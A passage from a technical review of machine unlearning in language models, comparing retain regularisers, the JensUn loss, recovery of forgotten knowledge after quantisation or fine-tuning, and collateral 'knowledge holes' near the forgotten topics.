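Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, ran such sweeps on a dataset they call LPF, for "less prominent facts". It has 100 questions to forget and 500 to keep, on five historical topics that include the Challenger disaster and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They count a fact as remembered if the model gives the answer to any of 15 rewordings of the question, asked alone or after three retained questions with their answers. Compared with asking each question once, this strict test raised measured accuracy by 31 points for the original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and by 43 points for one unlearned model. Asking each question only once can therefore make forgetting look much stronger than it is.

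They also had a language model compare the unlearned model's replies to general instructions with the original model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the unlearned model wins, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no loss of quality. The table shows part of the sweep over retain weights. Each run made 60 passes over the data.

| Method | Retain weight | Target | Retained | Win rate |
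|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 76% | 52.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.5 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.21 |
| Gradient difference | 0.8 | 8% | 78.0% | 0.31 |
| Gradient difference | 0.98 | 67% | 84.4% | 0.18 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 19% | 51.8% | 0.38 |
| RMU | 1.2 | 25% | 53.3% | 0.44 |
| JensUn | 0.5 | 0% | 49.2% | 0.48 |
| JensUn | 2 | 2% | 48.8% | 0.50 |
| JensUn | 3 | 38% | 49.3% | 0.52 |
| JensUn | 5 | 48% | 50.3% | 0.52 |

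Raising the retain weight of JensUn, the paper's own method, from 2 to 3 increased the model's recall of the target facts from 2% to 38%. Retained accuracy rose by only half a point, and the change in win rate was well within the error for 100 comparisons, so the higher weight reversed much of the forgetting with no measurable gain.

The choice of retained score matters as much as the choice of setting. Gradient difference was trained on the retained questions in this table, so its score on them, though far above the original model's, is weak evidence of better retained knowledge. Its replies had become much worse, as measured by win rate. At a retain weight of 0.98, the win rate was only 0.18 even though the model still recalled most of the target, so weak forgetting does not guarantee good protection. Some of the damage may come from 60 passes over short factual answers rather than from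 the forget loss.

The learning rate involves a similar trade-off. Raising RMU's rate from 0.00001 to 0.00007 cut target accuracy from 35% to 12%, but it also cut MMLU accuracy from 58.6% to 49.6%. Raising it further to 0.0001 caused no more forgetting and cut the win rate from 0.38 to 0.20. That setting is off the Pareto front, so a comparison based on it would make RMU look worse than it is.

The main comparison used ten passes over the data, with five rewordings of each question. Its 100 retained questions were not used in training.

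| Method | Target | Retained | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76% | 60.1% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 2% | 46.8% | 57.5% | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 57.6% | 0.27 |
| RMU | 12% | 59.1% | 49.6% | 0.37 |
| KL divergence | 1% | 51.3% | 58.1% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 0.48 |

Gradient difference, KL divergence and JensUn all removed nearly everything in the forget set, so their other scores are directly comparable. Their MMLU scores are within a point of each other, but their win rates range from 0.22 to 0.48. The KL baseline uses KL divergence both to train the model towards refusing the forget questions and to keep its outputs steady on the retain set, so its win rate of 0.36 doesn't measure the effect of the KL retain penalty alone. The sweeps covered only two learning rates and one retain weight for this baseline, so a better setting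 may exist.

### JensUn's bounded loss

JensUn replaces KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \frac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ does not change the value, which never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The forget loss uses this measure to compare the model's output with a fixed refusal, "No idea", repeated to the length of the original answer. The retain loss uses it to compare the updated model's outputs with the original model's on retain examples.

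Singh and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to the start of training. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the refusal. The gradient of the forget loss on the model's raw scores, added up over the vocabulary, has size $2(1-q)$ under KL divergence and

$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

under the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For example:

| Probability of the refusal token | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
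|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

A model that can still answer the question gives the refusal a very low probability, so the gradient of the KL divergence is largest at the start, when the retain penalty has no gradient to oppose it. The gradient of the Jensen-Shannon divergence starts small and grows as the refusal becomes more likely, and by then the retain loss can counteract it. In the experiments, the win rate dropped early under KL divergence and never recovered, but it stayed stable under JensUn, which uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The Jensen-Shannon gradient is also smaller overall, but this probably matters less because the optimiser, a form of Adam, largely cancels constant differences in scale.

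Even so, accuracy on the retain set fell during the first 50 steps of JensUn training and returned to its original level only around step 175. The model had stopped answering the target questions by step 100, so ending training then would have left more collateral loss than continuing.

At the end, accuracy on unseen retained questions was still four points below its original level, and about 4% of answers to the retained training questions were refusals or repeated fragments of a refusal. This share ranged from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9% for questions on topics close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

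The loss near the target is much larger on RWKU. Singh and colleagues used JensUn to remove knowledge of ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights. Accuracy on direct questions about them fell from 78.6% to 6.1%, and the win rate was 0.52, so general replies were as good as before. But accuracy on neighbouring knowledge fell from 60.8% to 42.4%, a loss of almost a third. Gradient difference left neighbouring accuracy slightly lower, at 40.4%, and target accuracy at 22.1%. Multiplying JensUn's learning rate by 2.5 lowered target accuracy by another three points and neighbouring accuracy by another seven.

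### Forgetting that rounding can undo

All these scores measure what a model answers just after unlearning. Regularisation can also have a drawback they don't measure, because a model held close to its original weights may stop giving the answers while keeping most of the knowledge.

An early sign of this came from quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested its effect on unlearned models from the MUSE benchmark. Models unlearned with a retain regulariser kept an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision, but 83% after rounding to four bits. Rounding to eight bits changed little.

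The size of the rounding steps explains this. If the largest weight in a group is 200, the permitted values are 25 apart at four bits and about 1.6 apart at eight. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 34, both values round to 25 at four bits, and the change disappears. A change of 4 crosses a rounding boundary in only about one weight in six, so four-bit rounding erases most, but not all, of a small update.

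The table gives word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100, for NPO with a KL penalty.

| Model | News, target | News, retained | Books, target | Books, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, full precision | 36.6 | 33.3 | 13.7 | 35.1 |
| Unlearned, four bits | 53.7 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 50.4 |
| Original, four bits | 54.4 | 48.2 | 36.8 | 50.5 |

After rounding, the unlearned model scored almost the same as the rounded original. Rounding restored knowledge the model was meant to keep as well as the knowledge it was meant to forget, so most of the collateral loss was as easy to reverse as the forgetting.

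Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the return of unlearned content after quantisation to both retain regularisers and the small learning rates that researchers use to avoid damaging the model. A small learning rate can be enough to cause this without a regulariser. NPO with no retain loss scored zero on the news target at full precision and 25.4 after quantisation to four bits.

The proposed remedy was a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. With gradient ascent and replay on the books, it cut the target score after rounding from 33.7 to 4.8 and slightly raised retained knowledge at full precision, but accuracy on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1% to 0.2%. With NPO and a KL penalty, rounding no longer brought back much word-for-word text, but the model still answered questions about the target as well as before.

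Later work showed that not every unlearned model has this weakness. Singh and colleagues unlearned an LPF model with JensUn, and it still recalled none of the target when quantised to eight or four bits.

### Suppressed answers and removed knowledge

Further training also tests how deep forgetting goes, because it can bring back knowledge that a model still holds. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief later training restores performance to near its original level. They distinguish this from irreversible collapse, in which performance stays low on everything. Unlearning aims for a third outcome, in which only the target knowledge stays lost.

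Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, received 100 successive requests to delete scientific abstracts and program code. The table shows percentage accuracy for two forget losses, each with a KL penalty on the retain set.

| Forget loss | Learning rate | Target, unlearned | Retained, unlearned | Target, later | Retained, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 78.9 | 65.5 | | |
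| Gradient ascent | 0.000003 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 81.0 | 63.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| NPO | 0.000003 | 78.8 | 65.5 | 83.8 | 65.4 |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 64.3 | 55.9 | 60.7 | 54.2 |

Gradient ascent appeared to remove almost all of the model's knowledge at both learning rates. The model trained at the low rate later recovered nearly all of it, while the one trained at the high rate recovered none. NPO caused no forgetting at the low rate. At the high rate it caused lasting forgetting, but also a lasting loss of about ten points on the retained text. None of these runs produced a lasting loss limited to the target.

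Some of the later training used the deleted text itself, which would teach that text even to a model that had never seen it. The recovery of retained accuracy and the model's activations are therefore better evidence that the knowledge had survived. After gentle unlearning, the main directions of variation in each layer's activations stayed close to the original model's, and later training on unrelated text restored them about as well as training on the deleted text did. After aggressive unlearning, these directions changed across many layers and did not recover.

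*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* attributes the difference to where the changes occur. A small change near the output can make the right token very unlikely while the earlier layers still compute everything needed to produce it. When changes are spread over many layers, they compound, and no single correction near the output reverses them.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found the same gap between outputs and internals in classification networks. After unlearning, the networks failed on the forgotten classes because the last layer's features no longer matched the classifier that takes them as input. But the features still separated those classes well, and a simple linear classifier trained on them came close to the original accuracy. The paper also showed that changing only the final classifier can give almost zero accuracy on the forget set while preserving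 accuracy on the rest. Such a model would appear at the best corner of an ordinary trade-off curve even though its features had lost nothing. The paper's own methods tie the classifier to the average features of each class, so that training can't succeed merely by misaligning the two. This reduced the forgotten information in the features and kept retained accuracy high.

### Rewarding distance from the original weights

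If shallow forgetting comes from staying too close to the original weights, a regulariser could instead reward moving away. Weight divergence regularisation does this by minimising

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. This is the reverse of an L2 penalty. The objective has no forget loss at all. The retain loss keeps the chosen knowledge in place while the weights move, and whatever it does not protect tends to fade.

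Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, developed the method on image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set for comparison. The forget set was 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a retrained model recognises typical aeroplanes anyway, so typical ones can't be used to test whether unlearning worked. The retrained model recognised just under half of the unusual photographs, and models unlearned with several standard methods recognised about the same share. After further training on the retain set alone, the unlearned models recognised nearly all the deleted photographs, while the retrained model still recognised just under half. That training included none of the deleted photographs, so the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

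Across more than ten methods, models that had moved farther from their original weights generally regained less of what they had forgotten. This distance predicted lasting removal better than the barrier between the old and new weights, which is the drop in performance along the straight line connecting them. One method created a large barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and its forgetting did not last as well as that of the methods that moved them farthest.

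A correlation across methods could have other causes, since the methods differ in many ways. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore added the distance reward as a second stage after two existing methods, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers. The forgetting was then much more durable, which suggests that the added movement itself helps. Adding random noise to all the weights and then training on the retain set also worked well. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) develops a similar method that repeatedly mixes the weights with random starting values.

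The methods with the most lasting removal also caused the most collateral loss, with the lowest accuracy on unseen test images. In the language models of Wybitul and colleagues, weight divergence likewise did far more damage than RMU. Rewarding distance from the original weights encourages any change that the retain examples don't penalise, including changes that harm other capabilities.

### Whether lasting removal needs large changes

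The studies by Siddiqui, Zhang, Xu and their colleagues suggest that unlearning is shallow when the weights change little. The best evidence against this comes from JensUn. Singh and colleagues unlearned LPF for 400 steps with four methods, then trained each model further, either on unrelated facts or on the retain set. The table shows how much of the target the models recalled.

| Method | Win rate | After unlearning | After unrelated facts | After the retain set |
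|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.15 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 0.38 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 0.36 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 0.53 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

KL divergence and JensUn differ by one point on the ordinary measure of forgetting, but by at least 40 points after later training. JensUn also had the best win rate, so at least here, lasting removal of the target was compatible with preserving general behaviour. After 200 steps, JensUn had removed the whole target, but 23% of it came back after training on the retain set. Doubling the number of steps almost eliminated this recovery without lowering the win rate. Even when the later training included two of the five forgotten topics, recall on the other three rose to no more than 15%.

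The JensUn results do not show that lasting removal is possible with small changes to the weights. Singh and colleagues argue that balanced gradients change the model less, but their evidence is that its behaviour was preserved, not that its weights stayed close to their old values. The forgetting survived four-bit rounding, which suggests that the weights may have moved a fair amount. The learning rate alone can't explain the result, because gradient difference used the same rate and number of steps but produced only shallow forgetting.

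Distance is an imperfect measure of removal, as it is of harm, because weights can move a long way in directions that leave the outputs unchanged. A small change could be enough if it reached a weight that only the target uses, and later training on other material would not move that weight back. Two earlier results support this. In *LACUNA*, changing only the weights known to store the target made its removal among the most lasting. CIR, which removes common components from each update, left less recoverable knowledge while barely changing the loss on general text. For methods that can't find such weights, moving all the weights farther may be a crude substitute.

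Even then, the trade-off depends on how strongly the regulariser is weighted. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested a range of weights for a regulariser designed to make forgetting more robust. At 0.0001, the forgetting was fragile. At 0.001, it was more robust, with no reported drop in retained accuracy. At 0.01, accuracy fell on retained questions that the model had not seen in training. Accuracy on the retained questions it had seen fell only at 1, so testing on those alone would have missed the damage at 0.01.

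## Damage measured near to and far from the target

Researchers test an unlearned model on material closely and distantly related to the target to find out which subjects it has lost knowledge of. Trade-off curves do not show this because they plot a single score for retained knowledge.

### Ten subjects from Wikipedia

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects by similarity of meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each subject. They removed each of the 100 forget sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL.

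They measured damage by the rise in perplexity. When perplexity rises fivefold, the typical probability of the correct next token falls to a fifth. These are the average results for gradient ascent on Llama, together with the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of passage:

| Passages | Rise in perplexity | Accuracy before | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.2 times | 61.4% | 9.3 points |
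| Same subject | 3.8 times | 57.9% | 3.6 points |
| Other subjects | 2.4 times | 59.0% | 2.9 points |

The damage shrank with distance but was still substantial on unrelated subjects. Its size depended on whether it was measured by perplexity or by question answering. The model still answered 52.1% of the questions about the forget set, so it kept most of that knowledge even though it assigned the passages much lower probability. The accuracy losses on the same subject and on other subjects differed by only 0.7 points, so distance mattered much less for answers than for perplexity. Su and colleagues tested question answering only with this model and method.

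Gradient ascent had no retain term in these runs, and Su and colleagues link its heavy damage to that. It is unclear whether the NPO and UNDIAL runs had one, because the paper gives their settings only as the defaults of OpenUnlearning, a software library. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) let users of the library choose the retain loss, and they point out that earlier benchmarks implemented NPO in different ways, so a method's name does not show whether a run had a retain term.

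### Leaked damage relative to forgetting

NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage than gradient ascent, but they also forgot very little. They raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%, while gradient ascent raised it almost thirteenfold on Qwen. To allow for this, Su and colleagues divide the damage on a test set $e$ by the damage on the forget set $f$:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(P'_e/P_e)}{\log(P'_f/P_f)}$$

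Here $P$ is the perplexity before unlearning and $P'$ the perplexity afterwards. A ratio of 0 means the test set was not damaged, and a ratio of 1 means it was damaged as much as the target. For the average rises in the table, the ratio is 0.81 on the same subject and 0.54 on other subjects.

A method that does little damage can have nearly the same ratio as one that does a lot. If it raises perplexity by 20% on the target and by 10% on another subject, its ratio is 0.52, almost the same as gradient ascent's. The low damage from NPO and UNDIAL is therefore not evidence that they are more selective. Su and colleagues use the ratio to train a predictor and do not rank the three methods by it.

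### Predicting damage before unlearning

The predictor estimates $\rho$ from a forget set and a test set before any unlearning happens. It uses 80 numbers that describe the two sets, such as passage length, vocabulary variety and how similar the passages within each set are to one another. Other numbers compare the two sets, including the distance between their average embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text). The predictor doesn't need gradients or an unlearned model.

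For each model and method, Su and colleagues fitted three standard kinds of regression to the results of finished unlearning runs. They left out each of nine subjects in turn and predicted the damage from forget sets in that subject, then tested the predictor on a tenth subject they had not used for training. The figures below are for the best of the three regressions in each case. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\rho$ that the predictions explain.

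| Model | Method | $R^2$, nine subjects | $R^2$, tenth subject | Average error, tenth subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Llama | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.05 |

Picking the best regression after seeing the results overstates how well the predictor would work in use. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the regression that scored best on the nine subjects reached only 0.50 on the tenth, not 0.75.

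The distance between the two sets' average embeddings was by far the strongest predictor of damage, with less damage when the sets were further apart. This agrees with the theory that damage increases with overlap. Forget sets with longer passages, or with passages that closely resembled one another, also tended to cause more damage elsewhere.

Someone choosing between several forget sets mainly needs to know which will do the most harm, so the order of the predictions matters more than their exact values. The paper gives conflicting rank correlations between predicted and actual damage. It reports 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL, but a separate table for Llama, which describes the same test procedure, gives 0.54 and 0.59. In that table, a predictor that used only the relation between the average embeddings scored 0.43 for gradient ascent and 0.60 for UNDIAL, so the other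 features improved the ranking only for gradient ascent.

The predictor also saves less work than its purpose suggests, because it learns from unlearning runs on 90 forget sets, and each combination of model and method needs its own set of runs. Training it could be worth the effort for a company that handles many deletion requests, but not for a single request. Its inputs don't describe the retain set, so it can't estimate how much a particular retain set would help. Su and colleagues suggest adding retain data on the subjects the predictor marks as vulnerable, but they did not test this.

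### Distances within one field

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured distance more finely than ten broad subjects allow. For *RippleBench*, they extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each. A language model then wrote about 353,000 questions from the articles. For the topic of influenza B virus, the first ten articles include other influenza viruses, and herd immunity appears between ranks 250 and 500. Articles beyond rank 500 have little to do with the topic.

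In tests of eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell most on the topics closest to the target under all eight, and with most of them the loss shrank as the distance grew. The clearest exceptions were gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. Both left accuracy well below its original level at every distance. Gradient difference trains on retain data throughout, so a retain term does not guarantee protection even for topics far from the target.

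Rinberg and colleagues also repeated part of the test on other models. ELM, which trains a model to imitate one without the target knowledge, produced nearly the same curve on four models with 7 to 34 billion weights. RMU also produced similar curves on the two models where they tried it. The Wikipedia models differed much more from one another, but they had been deliberately trained to separate biology to different degrees. Ordinary models may be more alike internally, in which case results would carry over between them better than the Wikipedia experiment suggests.

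Unlearning can badly damage knowledge closest to the target even when scores on broader tests of the same field barely fall. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, used GPT-5.2 to write 100 harmless expert questions on topics next to the hazardous biology in WMDP. Zephyr-7B answered 98% of them correctly before unlearning with RMU and 47% afterwards. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, and its accuracy on MMLU's school and college biology questions from 72.0% to 69.2%. A human expert checked the matching set of cybersecurity questions but not the biology set, so some of the biology questions may be flawed. But flawed questions would not explain the drop, since the original model's answers matched the answer key on nearly all of them.

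### Knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for damage in free-form answers, which multiple-choice tests do not require. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer is not in the forget set.

All four methods tested include a retain term. Three were tested on removing 50 harmful answers, on subjects such as drugs and weapons, from Mistral-7B-Instruct. These were gradient ascent with a KL penalty, NPO with replay, and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent and replay with training the model to give irrelevant answers on the forget set.

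These three methods used TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions about common misconceptions, as the retain set. The fourth method was RMU, represented by the version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's designers released after removing hazardous knowledge of biology from it.

Ko and colleagues built the adjacent prompts by extracting keywords from the forget texts and having a language model write harmless questions around them. For a harmful text on how to mix two chemicals, an adjacent question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model then removed invalid questions and any that could be answered using the forget set. This left 161 questions for the first three methods and 105 for RMU. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an unfinished reply.

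The search for failures further away used reinforcement learning:

1. A second language model rewrites a starting question, taken from the adjacent prompts or from questions based on the retain set.
2. The unlearned model answers the new question.
3. A judge gives a reward of 0 if the question is invalid and 10 if it is valid but the answer is gibberish, with values in between for other poor answers.
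4. The second model trains on these rewards, with a bonus for varied questions, so it gets better at finding failures.

Ko and colleagues kept only the questions with the maximum score of 10, then removed near-duplicates and any that overlapped with the forget set. The table compares these questions with the adjacent ones and with two general tests. MT-Bench scores open-ended answers from 1 to 10. In cells with two figures, the first is from before unlearning and the second is from after.

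| Method | Adjacent, average mark | Adjacent, lowest mark | Distant, lowest mark | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3, 3.5 | 38.5% | 89.4% | 6.7, 5.1 | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 7.3, 2.3 | 75.2% | 89.4% | 6.7, 5.5 | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPO with replay | 7.3, 3.7 | 31.7% | 82.3% | 6.7, 6.0 | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 7.8, 4.5 | 45.7% | 98.7% | 7.3, 7.0 | 58.5%, 57.4% |

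The results on adjacent questions are the stronger evidence, because Ko and colleagues wrote those questions without looking at how the unlearned models answered. Between a third and three quarters of the unlearned models' answers got the lowest mark, which the original models never got on the same questions. MMLU scores fell by at most 2.3 points, but other general tests showed larger losses. LLMU lost about a quarter of its MT-Bench score, and its accuracy on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 79.9% to 69.2%.

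Every question in the distant set had already drawn gibberish during the search, so 98.7% means only that nearly all the known failures happened again. It does not measure how often an ordinary user would meet one. The questions that the search found for RMU were also mostly about viruses, vaccines and related treatments, so they were not far from the target. For the other three methods, the search found failures on everyday subjects. For example, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with KL repeated the word "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. Damage to unrelated subjects therefore occurs under these regularisers, but the search cannot measure how common it is.

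Much of the adjacent damage may come from training until forgetting is complete. Ko and colleagues trained with the first three methods until the models gave no harmful answers to the forget prompts, but they also checked LLMU earlier in training. At step 600, 4% of its answers to the forget prompts were still harmful (two out of 50), and only 0.6% of its answers to adjacent questions got the lowest mark. By step 740, none of its answers to the forget prompts were harmful, but 38.5% of its adjacent answers got the lowest mark. These figures come from a single run, and LLMU's results vary considerably between runs. In three repeat runs that updated all the weights, the average adjacent mark was 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The average MT-Bench score in those runs was 6.6, close to the original 6.7, so adjacent damage can occur with almost no change in the general score.

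### Repairing the holes

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the holes they had found in the model unlearned with LLMU by fine-tuning it on the adjacent and distant questions they had collected. One version used the ordinary prediction loss and the other a KL penalty. They then ran the search again on each fine-tuned model.

| Repair | Harmful answers | Adjacent, lowest mark | Distant questions used in repair, lowest mark | Newly found questions, lowest mark |
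|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.5% | 89.4% | |
| Prediction loss | 10% | 0% | 10.6% | 65.5% |
| KL penalty | 90% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% |

The KL repair fixed every known hole but also brought back nearly all the harmful answers. Its figure for new holes was low, probably because the model had largely returned to its original state. The prediction loss restored much less harmful content, but the new search still found many failures.

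The second repair put the holes into the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Ko and colleagues kept the retain set at 817 examples: 600 distant questions, 100 adjacent ones and 117 from TruthfulQA. They ran three rounds, each with questions from a new search, and stopped each round when the harmful answers had disappeared.

| Round | Adjacent, lowest mark | Newly found questions, lowest mark |
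|---|---|---|
| Original retain set | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

The first round considerably improved answers to the adjacent questions, though 100 of those questions were now in the training data. It improved answers to the 600 distant questions much less, even though these were also in the training data, and 62% of those answers still scored below 2. A retain term can evidently fail on its own examples when the forget loss is strong enough. In the second round, answers to the adjacent questions were worse than with the original retain set. The changes between rounds may be partly chance, because LLMU's results varied so much between repeated runs.

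New holes appeared because the retain loss constrains only the model's answers to questions in the retain set. Each round of unlearning can achieve the same forgetting through different weight changes, which can damage answers that no retain example covers. The holes added to the retain set also replaced 700 TruthfulQA questions, so some earlier protection was lost. The search keeps only failures, so its figures would stay high even if holes had become much rarer. To tell whether a repair had made them rarer, researchers would need a fixed sample of questions on many subjects.

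### Models that also process images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) extended the search for knowledge holes to models that answer questions about images. The forget set contained 6,128 unsafe image-question pairs, and the retain set consisted of science questions.

Their 800 test prompts have the structure of harmful answers but concern harmless subjects. One asks the model to continue a numbered recipe for a bath bomb. The prompts are much like the neighbours in Chang and Lee's tests that share the target's sentence structure.

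The table shows the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer, the score on MM-Vet (a general test of image understanding), and the average score from 1 to 10 on the harmless prompts. SPAR is the paper's own method. The refusal method trains the model to answer "I don't know".

| Method | Retain term | LLaVA, harmful | LLaVA, MM-Vet | LLaVA, harmless prompts | Qwen, harmful | Qwen, MM-Vet | Qwen, harmless prompts |
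|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 65.0% | 23.8 | 7.2 | 17.0% | 47.3 | 7.2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | Yes | 60.3% | 24.2 | 2.9 | 24.8% | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| NPO | No | 0% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Refusal | No | 5.4% | 23.4 | 4.0 | 5.6% | 56.9 | 2.7 |
| RMU | Yes | 0% | 25.3 | 1.5 | 0% | 44.3 | 1.2 |
| SPAR | Yes | 0% | 25.4 | 7.1 | 80.3% | 54.0 | 7.2 |

You et al. write that all the existing methods forgot well and preserved the models' general ability, but this is inconsistent with their own results. Gradient ascent with KL barely reduced harmful answers on LLaVA and increased them on Qwen, while NPO destroyed both models. The claim does fit RMU and the refusal method, which preserved MM-Vet scores but did badly on the harmless prompts. The refusal method did better than RMU on those prompts with both models, even though only RMU had a retain term. How a method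 makes a model forget can therefore matter more for harmless prompts close to the target than whether it has a retain term.

SPAR builds on RMU and tries to keep the forget loss away from ordinary sentence structure:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the retain set and freeze it.
2. Run each forget answer through the frozen copy and find the two main directions of its activations, which the method treats as general language patterns.
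3. Reduce those directions in the activations of the model being trained, then apply RMU's forget loss to what remains.
4. Hide the content words and the image, and train the model to predict the remaining words of the forget answer.
5. Hold activations on retain examples close to those of the frozen copy.

On LLaVA, this removed all the harmful answers and left the score on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The test favours SPAR, though, because both the prompts and the fourth step use the structure of the forget answers. You et al. did not test harmless questions about the same subjects as the forget set.

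The result also depends on a narrow range of settings. With a retain weight of 200, SPAR still removed all the harmful answers, but the mark on harmless prompts was only 3.2. Raising the weight to 600 increased the mark to 7.1, preventing a great deal of collateral loss without weakening the forgetting. At 1,800, the model answered 66.7% of the attacks, as if no unlearning had taken place.

On Qwen, unlearning with SPAR raised the share of harmful answers from 17.0% to 80.3%. You and colleagues suggest that Qwen's shorter activation vectors make language patterns harder to separate from content, and that SPAR's filter wrongly treated Qwen's habit of refusing as a general pattern. Without the filter, the share was 18.7%, still slightly above the original, whereas plain RMU reduced it to zero. Another part of SPAR must therefore also have blocked forgetting on this model, possibly the training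 on the wording of the forget answers.

### The missing comparison

With a retain term, a model can keep its general test scores and still lose much of its ability to answer harmless questions near the target. RMU had this effect on Zephyr in biology and on the image models. Results further from the target are less consistent. RMU hardly changed Zephyr's MMLU accuracy, but when Diamant and colleagues used it to remove hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B, MMLU accuracy fell from 60.1% to 40.2%. Gradient difference reduced accuracy at every distance in RippleBench, and the searches on Mistral found failures on everyday subjects.

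We cannot tell from these experiments how much damage the retain terms prevented. Su and colleagues ran gradient ascent without a retain term and Ko and colleagues ran it with one, but they used different models, forget sets and measures. NPO without a retain term destroyed both image models, whereas NPO with replay kept Mistral's MMLU score intact. This suggests that replay does much to protect general ability, but the models and tasks also differed. Chang and Lee did compare runs with and without a retain set, but they measured the damage only on three kinds of close neighbour.

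A direct test of whether general retain text mainly protects distant subjects would raise the retain weight from zero while keeping the model, forget set and forget loss the same. It would compare the runs at equal forgetting, on fixed questions at several distances from the target. Su and colleagues' 100 forget sets would suit this test well, since their ratio already adjusts for forgetting strength. If the hypothesis is right, the ratio should fall faster on other subjects than on the target's own subject as the retain weight rises.
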